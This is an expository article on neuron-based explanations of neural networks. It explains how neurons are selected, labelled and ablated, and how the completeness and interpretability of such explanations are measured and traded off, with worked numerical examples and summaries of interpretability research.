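# Can a Small Set of Labelled Neurons Explain a Neural Network? Completeness, Interpretability and the Limits of Neuron-Based Explanations

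## What a neuron-based explanation is

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. Training on large amounts of data determines the numbers used in these calculations. Because engineers do not choose the numbers one by one, they may build a network that classifies photographs very well without being able to say how it does so.

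A neuron-based explanation is an attempt to explain how a neural network produces an output. It describes, in words or pictures, what some of the network's smallest parts, its neurons, each respond to, and combines these descriptions into a reason for the output. For example, the reason might be that the network classified a photograph as a ski resort because the photograph contains snow, mountains and trees. Researchers disagree about how much such explanations can deliver, particularly about whether a few labelled neurons can cover what a network computes while keeping the explanation short and clear enough for a person to follow.

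### Neurons, layers and bases

A neuron receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer consists of many neurons that receive the same numbers but weight them differently, so a single equation covers all of them:

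$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of incoming numbers, each row of the matrix $W$ holds one neuron's weights, $b$ holds the biases, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, which acts on each entry separately. The result $h$ is a vector with one entry per neuron. If the layer has 512 neurons, each input to the network corresponds to one point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

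A basis is a set of directions used to give a point its coordinates. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations 3 and 1. In the neuron basis, which has one direction per neuron, the layer's activity is a point with coordinates 3 and 1. The two diagonals would serve equally well as a basis. Along one diagonal both neurons rise together, and along the other the first rises as the second falls. In this basis the same point has coordinates of about 2.8 and 1.4. The layer's activity is unchanged, but an explanation that labels the diagonals will use different words from one that labels the neurons.

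It makes sense to try neurons first because an elementwise nonlinearity gives training some incentive to line up features (properties of the input that the network represents) with single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in a purely linear part of a network, one could mix the coordinates with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the next set of weights, and have a model that computes exactly the same thing. There is therefore no reason to expect a coordinate there to be more meaningful than any other direction. An elementwise nonlinearity breaks this symmetry and makes the neuron basis what they call a privileged basis. Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The leading suspected cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using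 overlapping directions.

In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a neuron applies one small set of weights at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations called a channel. One channel counts as one neuron. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 channels. Where a single number per image is needed, the paper uses the channel's highest activation.

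Language models are mostly transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token through a stack of blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens. Feed-forward blocks, or MLP blocks, then work on each token's vector separately, and these contain the neurons. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the block as

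$$m = \mathrm{act}(xW_1)\,W_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the token's vector, typically to four times its length. The nonlinearity then acts on each value, and $W_2$ projects the result back to the original length. The values between the nonlinearity and $W_2$ are the MLP activations, and each is a neuron. The projected vector $m$ is the MLP output. Its coordinates are not neurons in the sense used here, because no elementwise nonlinearity has acted on them. This difference is easy to overlook. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned alternatives used MLP outputs as the neurons.

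### Selecting, labelling, combining

Most neurons have little effect on any particular output, so the first step is to select those that matter. Bau and colleagues did this by ablation. They set the output of one channel at a time to zero and measured how far accuracy fell on a given class of scene. For "ski resort", they identified the four channels, out of 512, whose removal reduced accuracy most. When they removed all four together, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

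Testing neurons one by one takes a lot of computation in a language model with hundreds of thousands of them, so researchers usually estimate each neuron's contribution to the output with an attribution score. The simplest such score is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly. In one case study, Arora and colleagues kept a neuron only if its attribution score reached 0.5% of the summed scores of the model's five most likely next tokens.

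*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) traces the labelling of neurons to neuroscience in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a certain angle. The same experiment is easy to run on an artificial network. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate a neuron, and label the neuron based on the top nine.

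A computer can choose the label if it has a list of concepts to choose from. Bau and colleagues marked the regions of each image where a neuron's activation was in its top 1%, and compared them with the regions that an image-segmentation model assigned to each of 1,825 concepts. They measured agreement by intersection over union, the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The concept with the highest value became the label. A fixed list may lack the right description. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed labels built with AND, OR and NOT, and found that a neuron previously labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. The new label raised the agreement from 0.05 to 0.17. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced the list with generated text, which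 gave labels as specific as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

Language models now do much of this work. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to label and score all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote each label after reading passages of text that strongly activated the neuron. It was then given only the label and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In *LINE* (2026), a language model labels neurons in image networks and revises its labels over several rounds.

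All of these labels describe the function from an input to the neuron's activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a neuron explanation as a human-readable approximation of that function. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), most methods approximate it only at the highest activations. Such a label does not describe how the neuron affects the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which would have the same label whether it raised the probability that the next word begins with a capital letter or kept count of sentences.

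The third step therefore has to connect labels to effects. This is simple when the neuron is in the last hidden layer, because a single weight links it to each possible answer. Mu and Andreas examined a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and found a neuron that is active when the first sentence contains the word "man" and the second does not. Its weights favour the answer "contradiction". The label and weights together explain a small part of the model's behaviour and show a weakness in it, since a missing word is poor evidence of a contradiction.

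Deeper in a network, the effects pass through many other neurons. To explain how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues selected 257 neurons by attribution, picked by hand the 23 with the most meaningful labels, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The resulting explanation has two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since automated the whole process. Its software scores the neurons, clusters those with similar causes and effects, and passes the clusters to language models, which label and summarise them.

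### A small example from input to explanation

In an invented example, a network scores photographs for how likely they are to show a harbour. Its earlier layers reduce one photograph to three numbers: 3 for thin vertical lines, 2 for rippled texture and 1 for greenery. The last hidden layer has five ReLU neurons, and the harbour score is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by an output weight.

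| Neuron | Weighted sum | Activation | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × lines − greenery − 1 = 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| B | 2 × ripples − 1 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 × greenery − 2 × lines = −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D | ripples − greenery = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | lines − greenery = 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The score is 10, and the two largest contributions, from neurons A and B, supply 9 of those points. The explanation keeps only these two neurons. A person looks at the nine photographs on which A is most active, sees moored sailing boats in all of them, and labels the neuron "masts". The photographs for B show lakes and open sea, so the person labels it "water". Both output weights are positive, so the explanation is that the network scored this photograph highly as a harbour because it contains masts and water.

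Ablation can check the claim. Zero ablation replaces an activation with 0, which removes neuron A's 6 points and leaves a score of 4. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the neuron's average over some collection of inputs. If A averages 1 over all photographs, it still contributes 1.5 points after mean ablation, and the score falls only to 5.5. Zero ablation therefore measures the neuron's whole contribution, while mean ablation measures how much of it comes from responding to this photograph differently from the average.

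The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter a good deal for neuron C. Its activation is already 0, so zero ablation has no effect and C looks irrelevant. But suppose that C, which is most active on photographs of woodland, also averages 1. Mean ablation then lowers the score by 2 points, to 8. Compared with an average photograph, this one scored as a harbour partly because it lacked foliage, and the explanation in terms of masts and water leaves that out.

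Zero ablation is simpler, but Arora and colleagues caution that it may push a network into states that do not arise on real inputs, where its behaviour is a poor guide to how it normally works. They mostly use the mean, but the result then depends on which collection of inputs is chosen for the average. If the collection contained only harbour photographs, A's mean would be close to its present value, and ablating it would seem to do almost nothing.

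### Units other than neurons

The procedure does not require neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues count anything that yields one number per input as a unit, and researchers have selected and labelled several other kinds of unit using the same steps.

Principal components are directions computed from data. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, ran a million images through an image classifier and recorded a layer's channel activations at one random position per image, producing a cloud of a million points in activation space. The first principal component is the direction along which the cloud spreads most. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A component generally mixes many neurons. Its coordinate can be positive or negative, unlike the activation of a ReLU neuron, which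 is never negative. Zero on this coordinate is the average activity, and the two ends correspond to opposite properties.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train on the activity of a layer they want to understand. It rewrites the activity vector $h$ as a much longer vector $f$ of which only a few entries are active at once:

$$f = g(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

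The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, the two bias vectors and the nonlinearity $g$, traditionally ReLU, turn $h$ into feature activations. Each entry of $f$ is an SAE feature. Arora and colleagues used SAEs with eight times as many features as $h$ has entries. A second matrix, the decoder, rebuilds $h$ by adding up one learned direction per active feature, as Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* explains. The rebuilt vector only approximates $h$, so the features don't describe all of the layer's activity.

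A transcoder learns to produce an MLP block's output from the block's input, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct the activations it is given. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units take the place of the block's neurons, but they only approximate the block's output, just as an SAE only approximates the activations it reconstructs.

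### Two demands

People want an explanation to be complete and interpretable, whatever units it uses. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) defines completeness as an accurate description of how the system operates, and interpretability as a description of its internals that humans can understand. Either is easy to achieve without the other. Dey, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025) that the most complete explanation of a layer would simply display its equation. For the harbour network, that equation is the table above, which a patient reader could follow. But in an MLP block that expands vectors of 1,000 numbers to 4,000 neurons, the first matrix alone holds four million weights, and nobody would understand the layer from a complete printout of them. An explanation that names a single neuron, and says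 the photograph scored as a harbour because of the masts, is easy to understand, but it omits the water, the missing greenery and four of the ten points.

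## What it means for an explanation to be complete

*Explaining Explanations* treats completeness as a matter of degree. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate a network's behaviour in more situations. The most complete explanation is the network's full set of equations. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, these involve about 50 million parameters and about ten billion operations per image. Any explanation short enough to read leaves most of this out, so researchers need a way to measure how much of the network's behaviour it doesn't account for.

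They use several measures. These often disagree, because each answers a different question.

| Measure | Question | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in a layer's activity do the chosen directions capture? | 1 |
| Accuracy under cumulative ablation | How quickly does the network fail as one removes its top units? | A steep early fall |
| Faithfulness score | How much of a behaviour survives with only the chosen units intact? | 1 |
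| Circuit completeness score | How much of a behaviour survives without the chosen units? | 0 |

### Variation in a layer's activity

To compute explained variance, one runs many inputs through the network, records a layer's activity, and takes the variance of each coordinate, meaning its average squared distance from its own mean. For $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, sorted from the highest variance to the lowest, the top $k$ explain the share

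$$\mathrm{EV}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{Var}(a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(a_j)}$$

where $a_i$ is the coordinate along direction $i$. If ten directions explain 80%, then someone who knew only those ten coordinates, and filled in the average for all the others, would reproduce the layer's activity with a fifth of its variance missing.

The denominator is the same for every perpendicular basis, and the top $k$ principal components are by construction the $k$ directions with the largest numerator, so no set of $k$ neurons can explain more variance than they do. Only the size of the gap has to be measured by experiment. The formula also understates how much a neuron explains when its activation is correlated with another's. If two neurons always have the same activation, either one is enough to determine both, but the formula counts only half of their joint variance as explained by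 each.

A more serious problem is that a direction can vary a great deal without affecting the output. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has a variance of 9 and an outgoing weight of 0, and the second has a variance of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. The first neuron explains 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the layer's variance. But the output is 0 times the first activation plus 1 times the second, so the second neuron alone explains the output.

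An outgoing weight of exactly 0 is an extreme case, but a milder version of the problem affects every ReLU neuron. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 triples its activation and increases its variance ninefold, without changing the network's output. A neuron's share of the variance therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### Removing units and keeping them

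To find out which units a network relies on, one has to interfere with them. The simplest way is to rank the units by some estimate of importance, ablate the first, then the first two, and so on, and measure accuracy each time. If $A(k)$ is the accuracy after $k$ ablations and $A_{\mathrm{chance}}$ is the accuracy of guessing, the share of the network's ability lost is

$$L(k) = \frac{A(0) - A(k)}{A(0) - A_{\mathrm{chance}}}$$

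For the four ski-resort channels that Bau and colleagues removed, this gives (81.4 − 64.0)/(81.4 − 50), or about 55%. In the two-neuron network above, ablating the high-variance neuron would leave the curve flat.

Accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when an ablation changes the network's top answer. It also compares the network with the correct labels, but an explanation should cover the network's mistakes too. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore compare the ablated model with the original model's own predictions. Even a steep curve shows only that the network needs the top-ranked units, which may still be far from enough to produce the answer.

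In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) measured whether a set of directions in a layer holds enough information for the model's predictions. They kept only the layer's coordinates along those directions, trained a small network to rebuild the layer's activity from them, and fed the result to the remaining layers. Their completeness score is the resulting accuracy above chance, divided by the full model's accuracy above chance. A score of 1 means the directions hold all the information the model needs for its usual accuracy. However, the small network has 500 hidden units, and an explanation that lists only the directions leaves out what those units compute.

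To show why such a score is necessary, they use the example of a model that reports whether an odd number of independent on/off concepts are on. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so a set of units covering nine of ten concepts would score 0, and adding the tenth would raise the score to 1.

Work on language models mostly scores circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's units, and often of the connections between them, that researchers propose as the source of one behaviour. To score it, they choose a number $m$ that measures the behaviour. For a model continuing "The parents", this might be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", where a logit is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define

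$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the value for the whole model, $m(C)$ the value after ablating everything outside the circuit $C$, and $m(\varnothing)$ the value after ablating everything. They then ask what the circuit has missed by applying the same formula to the rest of the model:

$$\mathrm{Circuit\ completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

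A lower circuit completeness score is better, despite the name. A perfect circuit scores 0, because removing it should leave none of the behaviour.

Arora and colleagues, who use both formulas, also use "completeness" in another sense common for attribution methods. In this sense, an attribution method is complete if the total score stays the same from layer to layer, so that the scores add up to the output. The five contributions in the harbour example are complete in this sense because they add up to 10, the network's output. They would still be complete if the explanation then mentioned only one neuron.

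The harbour explanation kept neurons A and B, which supply 9 of the 10 points. With zero ablation, its faithfulness is 0.9 and its circuit completeness score is 0.1. The output here is a plain sum, and for such outputs the two scores always add up to 1, so the second is redundant. When units interact, the scores need not add up to 1, as in the small networks below. In these networks, every activation is 1 and ablation sets it to 0.

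| Output | Circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | {a} | 1 | 1 |
| max(a, b) | {a, b} | 1 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | {a} | 0 | 0 |
| min(a, max(b, c)) | {a, b} | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, neuron a alone keeps the output at 1, so the circuit {a} is perfectly faithful. But ablating a changes nothing, because b also keeps the output at 1. The circuit completeness score is therefore 1, the worst value, which correctly reflects that half of the mechanism is missing. Adding b makes both scores ideal. In the third row, by contrast, the network needs both neurons, so removing a destroys the behaviour, and {a} gets an ideal circuit completeness score even though it produces nothing by itself.

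In the last row, the network needs a together with either b or c. The circuit {a, b} has ideal scores, yet it omits c, which would take over if b failed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, have a stricter test that catches this. They require the circuit and the whole model to behave alike after the same damage, whatever part of the circuit one removes. If $F$ is the average performance and $K$ is any subset of the circuit, the gap

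$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. With $K$ = {b}, the damaged circuit outputs 0 and the damaged model outputs 1, so {a, b} fails.

Wang and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads, the parts that make up attention blocks. In the full model, the right name scored 3.56 logits higher than the wrong one on average. The circuit fell 0.46 short of that, which makes it 87% faithful. A simpler circuit without the backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail, was more faithful, falling short by only 0.1, but random damage soon showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit withstood random damage but failed when the researchers searched for the subsets of heads that produced the largest gaps, which reached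 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original performance. The 26 heads have over 67 million subsets, too many to check, so passing such a test means only that the search found no failure.

A score also depends on which parts of the model the researchers chose to ablate. Wang and colleagues left all MLP blocks intact, so their 87% is the score for 26 heads plus every neuron in the model. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. Marks and colleagues began their ablations at layer 2, because units in earlier layers tend to respond to specific words that might not recur in the test sentences. A circuit's scores also mean little unless its size is known, since the whole network always has ideal scores.

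All these scores compare outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the activations that an explanation predicts at each layer to match the model's own. Swapping all the labels in a circuit of labelled neurons would not change its scores, since ablation tests the choice of units without using their labels. Testing the labels in the same way would require predicting each neuron's activation from its label and running the network on those predictions.

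### One input, one task, all inputs

An explanation can be complete for one input and incomplete for another. In the harbour example, the circuit {A, B, D, E} has ideal scores under zero ablation because the woodland neuron, C, is inactive on that photograph. On a photograph with many trees, C might lower the score by several points, and the same circuit would leave out that effect.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains one input at a time. It scores a circuit on a single prompt about a hungry boy, where the model gives the next word, "eat", a probability of 0.98, and then extracts separate circuits for 15 other examples. Each circuit explains why the model gave a particular answer but cannot show whether the same neurons would matter in another sentence.

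Most circuit scores are averages over a task, so they can hide large differences between prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the GPT-2 circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that it matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probabilities, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

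The order of averaging also affects the result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Neither figure shows that the circuit differs from the model on both prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher percentages with the other order.

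Small changes to the task can also change the score. In one test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automated method found a circuit using sentences that mention two people. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences that mention three. Because the circuit scored so low even on two-person sentences, the test is weak evidence about how well good circuits transfer, but it shows that the score depends on the inputs used to measure it.

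Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict behaviour outside the original task, which is close to what *Explaining Explanations* requires of a complete explanation. The circuit identifies the repeated name and suppresses it, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. GPT-2 then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. The prediction was correct, but the circuit did not fully explain the new weakness, because some heads behaved in ways that had not appeared with the original sentences.

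Only the full equations are guaranteed to hold for every possible input. Explained variance and accuracy curves can cover a broad sample, such as a million assorted photographs, but they give one figure for the whole sample and do not explain why the network produced a particular output.

### What replaces an ablated activation

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resampled ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, often drawn at random. The replacement is therefore always a value the unit actually takes.

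The choice between the three can determine the score. Suppose the output is min(a, b), the circuit is {a}, and both neurons are 1 on the input in question. Across the dataset, a and b vary independently and are always either 0 or 1, with a equal to 1 on half of the inputs and b equal to 1 on three quarters of them.

| Ablation | Output with everything ablated | Output with only a intact | Faithfulness of {a} |
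|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Resampled (average over draws) | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

Under zero ablation, a explains nothing without b. Mean and resampled ablation leave b at its usual level, which is mostly on, so they count a as about half of the explanation or more. Their results differ because min is not linear, so the output at the average activations is not the average of the outputs.

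Faithfulness scores for real circuits are just as sensitive to the ablation method. Miller and colleagues found systematically lower faithfulness for the GPT-2 circuit with resampled ablation than with mean ablation. When they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores can exceed 100% because some units work against the answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can favour the answer more strongly than the full model does. For the same reason, adding units does not always raise the score. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that faithfulness moved unevenly towards 100% as the circuits grew.

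Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes everything a unit contributes, including what is the same for every input, so it is the right choice if the circuit should include the mechanism by which GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that mechanism in place and isolates how the model predicts which of the two names comes next. The researchers confirmed this on a tiny transformer whose program they knew. One of its connections carried only the positions of the tokens, which never vary, so the correct circuit includes the connection under zero ablation but can omit it under resampled ablation. Three automated search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers judged them by the kind of ablation the methods used.

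Replacing a unit's value can also do damage of its own. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of the information the unit carried about the input, from spoofing, where the new value makes later layers process the input as if it were a different one or something outside the training data. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's predictions least. On the GPT-2 name task, for the median attention head or MLP block, the loss with this constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampled ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their reasoning, the rest is due to spoofing, so the standard methods greatly exaggerate how much the model depends on a typical component. The fitted constant is less suitable for explaining the whole behaviour, because it can still carry information about the task even though it carries none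 about the individual input.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than mean ablation. It swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found this test much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. The paper favours mean ablation over activation patching, which takes replacement values from another prompt, because mean ablation led to much more complete circuits. This is probably because matched prompts share most of their content, so patching preserves the computations for that content and a circuit can omit them without losing any faithfulness.

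## What it means for an explanation to be interpretable, and why this trades off against completeness

An explanation can be hard to follow because one of its parts makes no sense, as when a neuron responds to both sailing boats and striped shirts and no label seems to fit. It can also be hard to follow because it has too many parts, even if each one is clear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat having clear parts and having few of them as separate requirements. They point out that even if every SAE feature stood for exactly one concept, thousands of features might be active on a single input, and nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms. Researchers therefore need separate measures for the individual parts and the whole explanation.

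### Measuring whether people understand the parts

One way to test whether people understand a neuron is to ask them to predict what activates it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images that strongly or weakly activate one channel of an image classifier. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images that a computer had optimised to activate the channel. Participants who saw no references did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Experts did no better than lay people.

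To get the best possible performance, the researchers took the two new photographs from the extremes of the channel's activations, so 92% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested the harder question of whether such images help people recognise what in a picture causes a high activation. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, only slightly more often than with no reference images. Other kinds of reference image helped about as much.

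A forced-choice test also examines one unit at a time. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared vision models with this kind of test and found that larger models, larger datasets, different architectures and different training schemes did not make single units easier to understand. The paper states that its approach assumes the network encodes features in individual units. If a network spreads a feature over many neurons, people could score well on each neuron without discovering the feature.

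For language models, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an odd-one-out test. The evaluator sees five short texts and has to pick out the only one that does not activate a given unit. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 SAE features from a small language model, the researchers scored 65% on average, but they scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the features in much the same order (a correlation of 0.85), so a language model can be used to test far more units than people could. Accuracy was up to 20% higher on texts with the strongest activations than on those with the weakest, so a test restricted to strong activations would overstate how well people understand a unit.

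Neither Borowski and colleagues' test nor the odd-one-out test needs a label. Paulo and Belrose see this as an advantage, because a person may grasp what a group of texts has in common without being able to describe it. But a neuron-based explanation consists of words or pictures that someone else has to use, and predicting a unit's activations from its label is harder than recognising a pattern in examples. Paulo and Belrose report mostly negative results from trying to run a model on predicted activations instead of an SAE's true ones.

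Averages over many units can also mislead. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. An average that counts every feature equally therefore makes the SAE look easier to understand than the explanations people build from it. The same could happen with neurons, because explanations use those with the largest effects, which may not be typical of the layer.

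### Measuring whether the whole is short enough

The simplest measure of an explanation's length is the number of units it contains. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also gives two others. Description length is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, given what the reader already knows. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice the choice is between counting units and counting bits.

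An explanation with fewer units can take more bits to specify. Suppose one explanation names 10 neurons from a layer of 4,096, and another names 8 features from an SAE with 65,536. Picking out one of 4,096 items takes 12 bits and picking out one of 65,536 takes 16, so the neurons take 120 bits and the SAE features 128. Counting units ignores the size of the dictionary they come from. It also treats a unit labelled "water" as equal to one whose label fills a paragraph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how SAE researchers who switched from counting active features to measuring description length gained a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and avoided splitting features unnecessarily.

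Still, a count of bits says little about whether a person has understood anything, since compressing a text file makes it shorter and unreadable. The most direct measure tests people on the explanation as a whole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's utility as

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

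where the predictions concern the model's behaviour on inputs that the person has not seen. If people predict a classifier's answer correctly 60% of the time without help and 75% with a list of labelled neurons, the list has a utility of 0.15. This measure depends on completeness as well as clarity, because even a very clear explanation won't help people predict behaviour that it doesn't cover. It cannot replace separate measures of the two, but it can show whether an added neuron helps the reader more than it burdens them.

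### The trade-off as a curve

Suppose the reader can follow $k$ units. The most complete explanation available to them in a basis $B$ is the best set of that size:

$$C_B(k) = \max_{S \subseteq B,\ |S| = k} \mathrm{completeness}(S)$$

Plotting $C_B(k)$ against $k$ gives the trade-off curve for that basis. If the curve rises steeply at the start, a few units account for most of what the network does. If it rises slowly, any explanation has to be either long or very incomplete.

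The curve for explained variance never falls, because a variance is never negative, and it never gets steeper, because the directions with the largest variances come first. For example, if four perpendicular directions have variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the best one explains 40% of the total, the best two 70%, the best three 90%, and all four 100%.

Under ablation, the curve need not behave like this, because some neurons lower the output. Suppose neurons a, b and c contribute 5, 3 and −3 to an output, for a total of 5. Keeping only a and b gives 8, which is more than the full output, so a faithfulness score can exceed its ideal value of 1. Completeness here therefore has to mean closeness to 1.

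| Units kept | Best set | Output under zero ablation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a} | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | {a, b} or {a, c} | 8 or 2 | 1.6 or 0.4 |
| 3 | {a, b, c} | 5 | 1 |

An explanation using one neuron is perfect, the best one using two is far off, and the one using all three is perfect again. The dip would disappear if the formula allowed $k$ units or fewer, since the reader could then use only $a$, but the definition alone would then guarantee that the curve never falls.

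Neuron a's perfect score is misleading. Ablating a leaves 3 − 3 = 0, so its circuit completeness score is also ideal, and it even passes Wang and colleagues' stricter test of removing parts of the circuit. Yet b and c are both active, and they go unnoticed only because they cancel on this input, which they might not do on another. A curve measured on a single input can therefore rise much faster than the curve for the whole task.

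The explanation at the far right of the curve is the complete record of every calculation the network performs on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. It always exists, and it amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. *Evaluating Explanations* rates it against the qualities that philosophers of science look for in an explanation. It is causal, accurate, precise and checkable, but it is no simpler than the network, it explains each input separately, and it predicts nothing new.

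### Proof length against guaranteed accuracy

Measured curves depend on the choice of ablation and test inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the trade-off that depends on neither choice. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. For each model, they proved a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs. The closer this bound is to the true accuracy, the tighter the proof. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out.

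An empty proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%. A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs and finds its exact accuracy. To construct proofs between these extremes, the researchers used what they had learned about how the models work. The models attend more to larger numbers, giving each number roughly 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, and copy the number they attend to.

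| Proof | Knowledge of the model it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | How the model divides into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole account of attending and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The figures are averages over the 151 models, with operation counts rounded to a power of two. The cubic proof shows that if a model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on more varied ones, so the computer doesn't need to check those. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is shorter by a further factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

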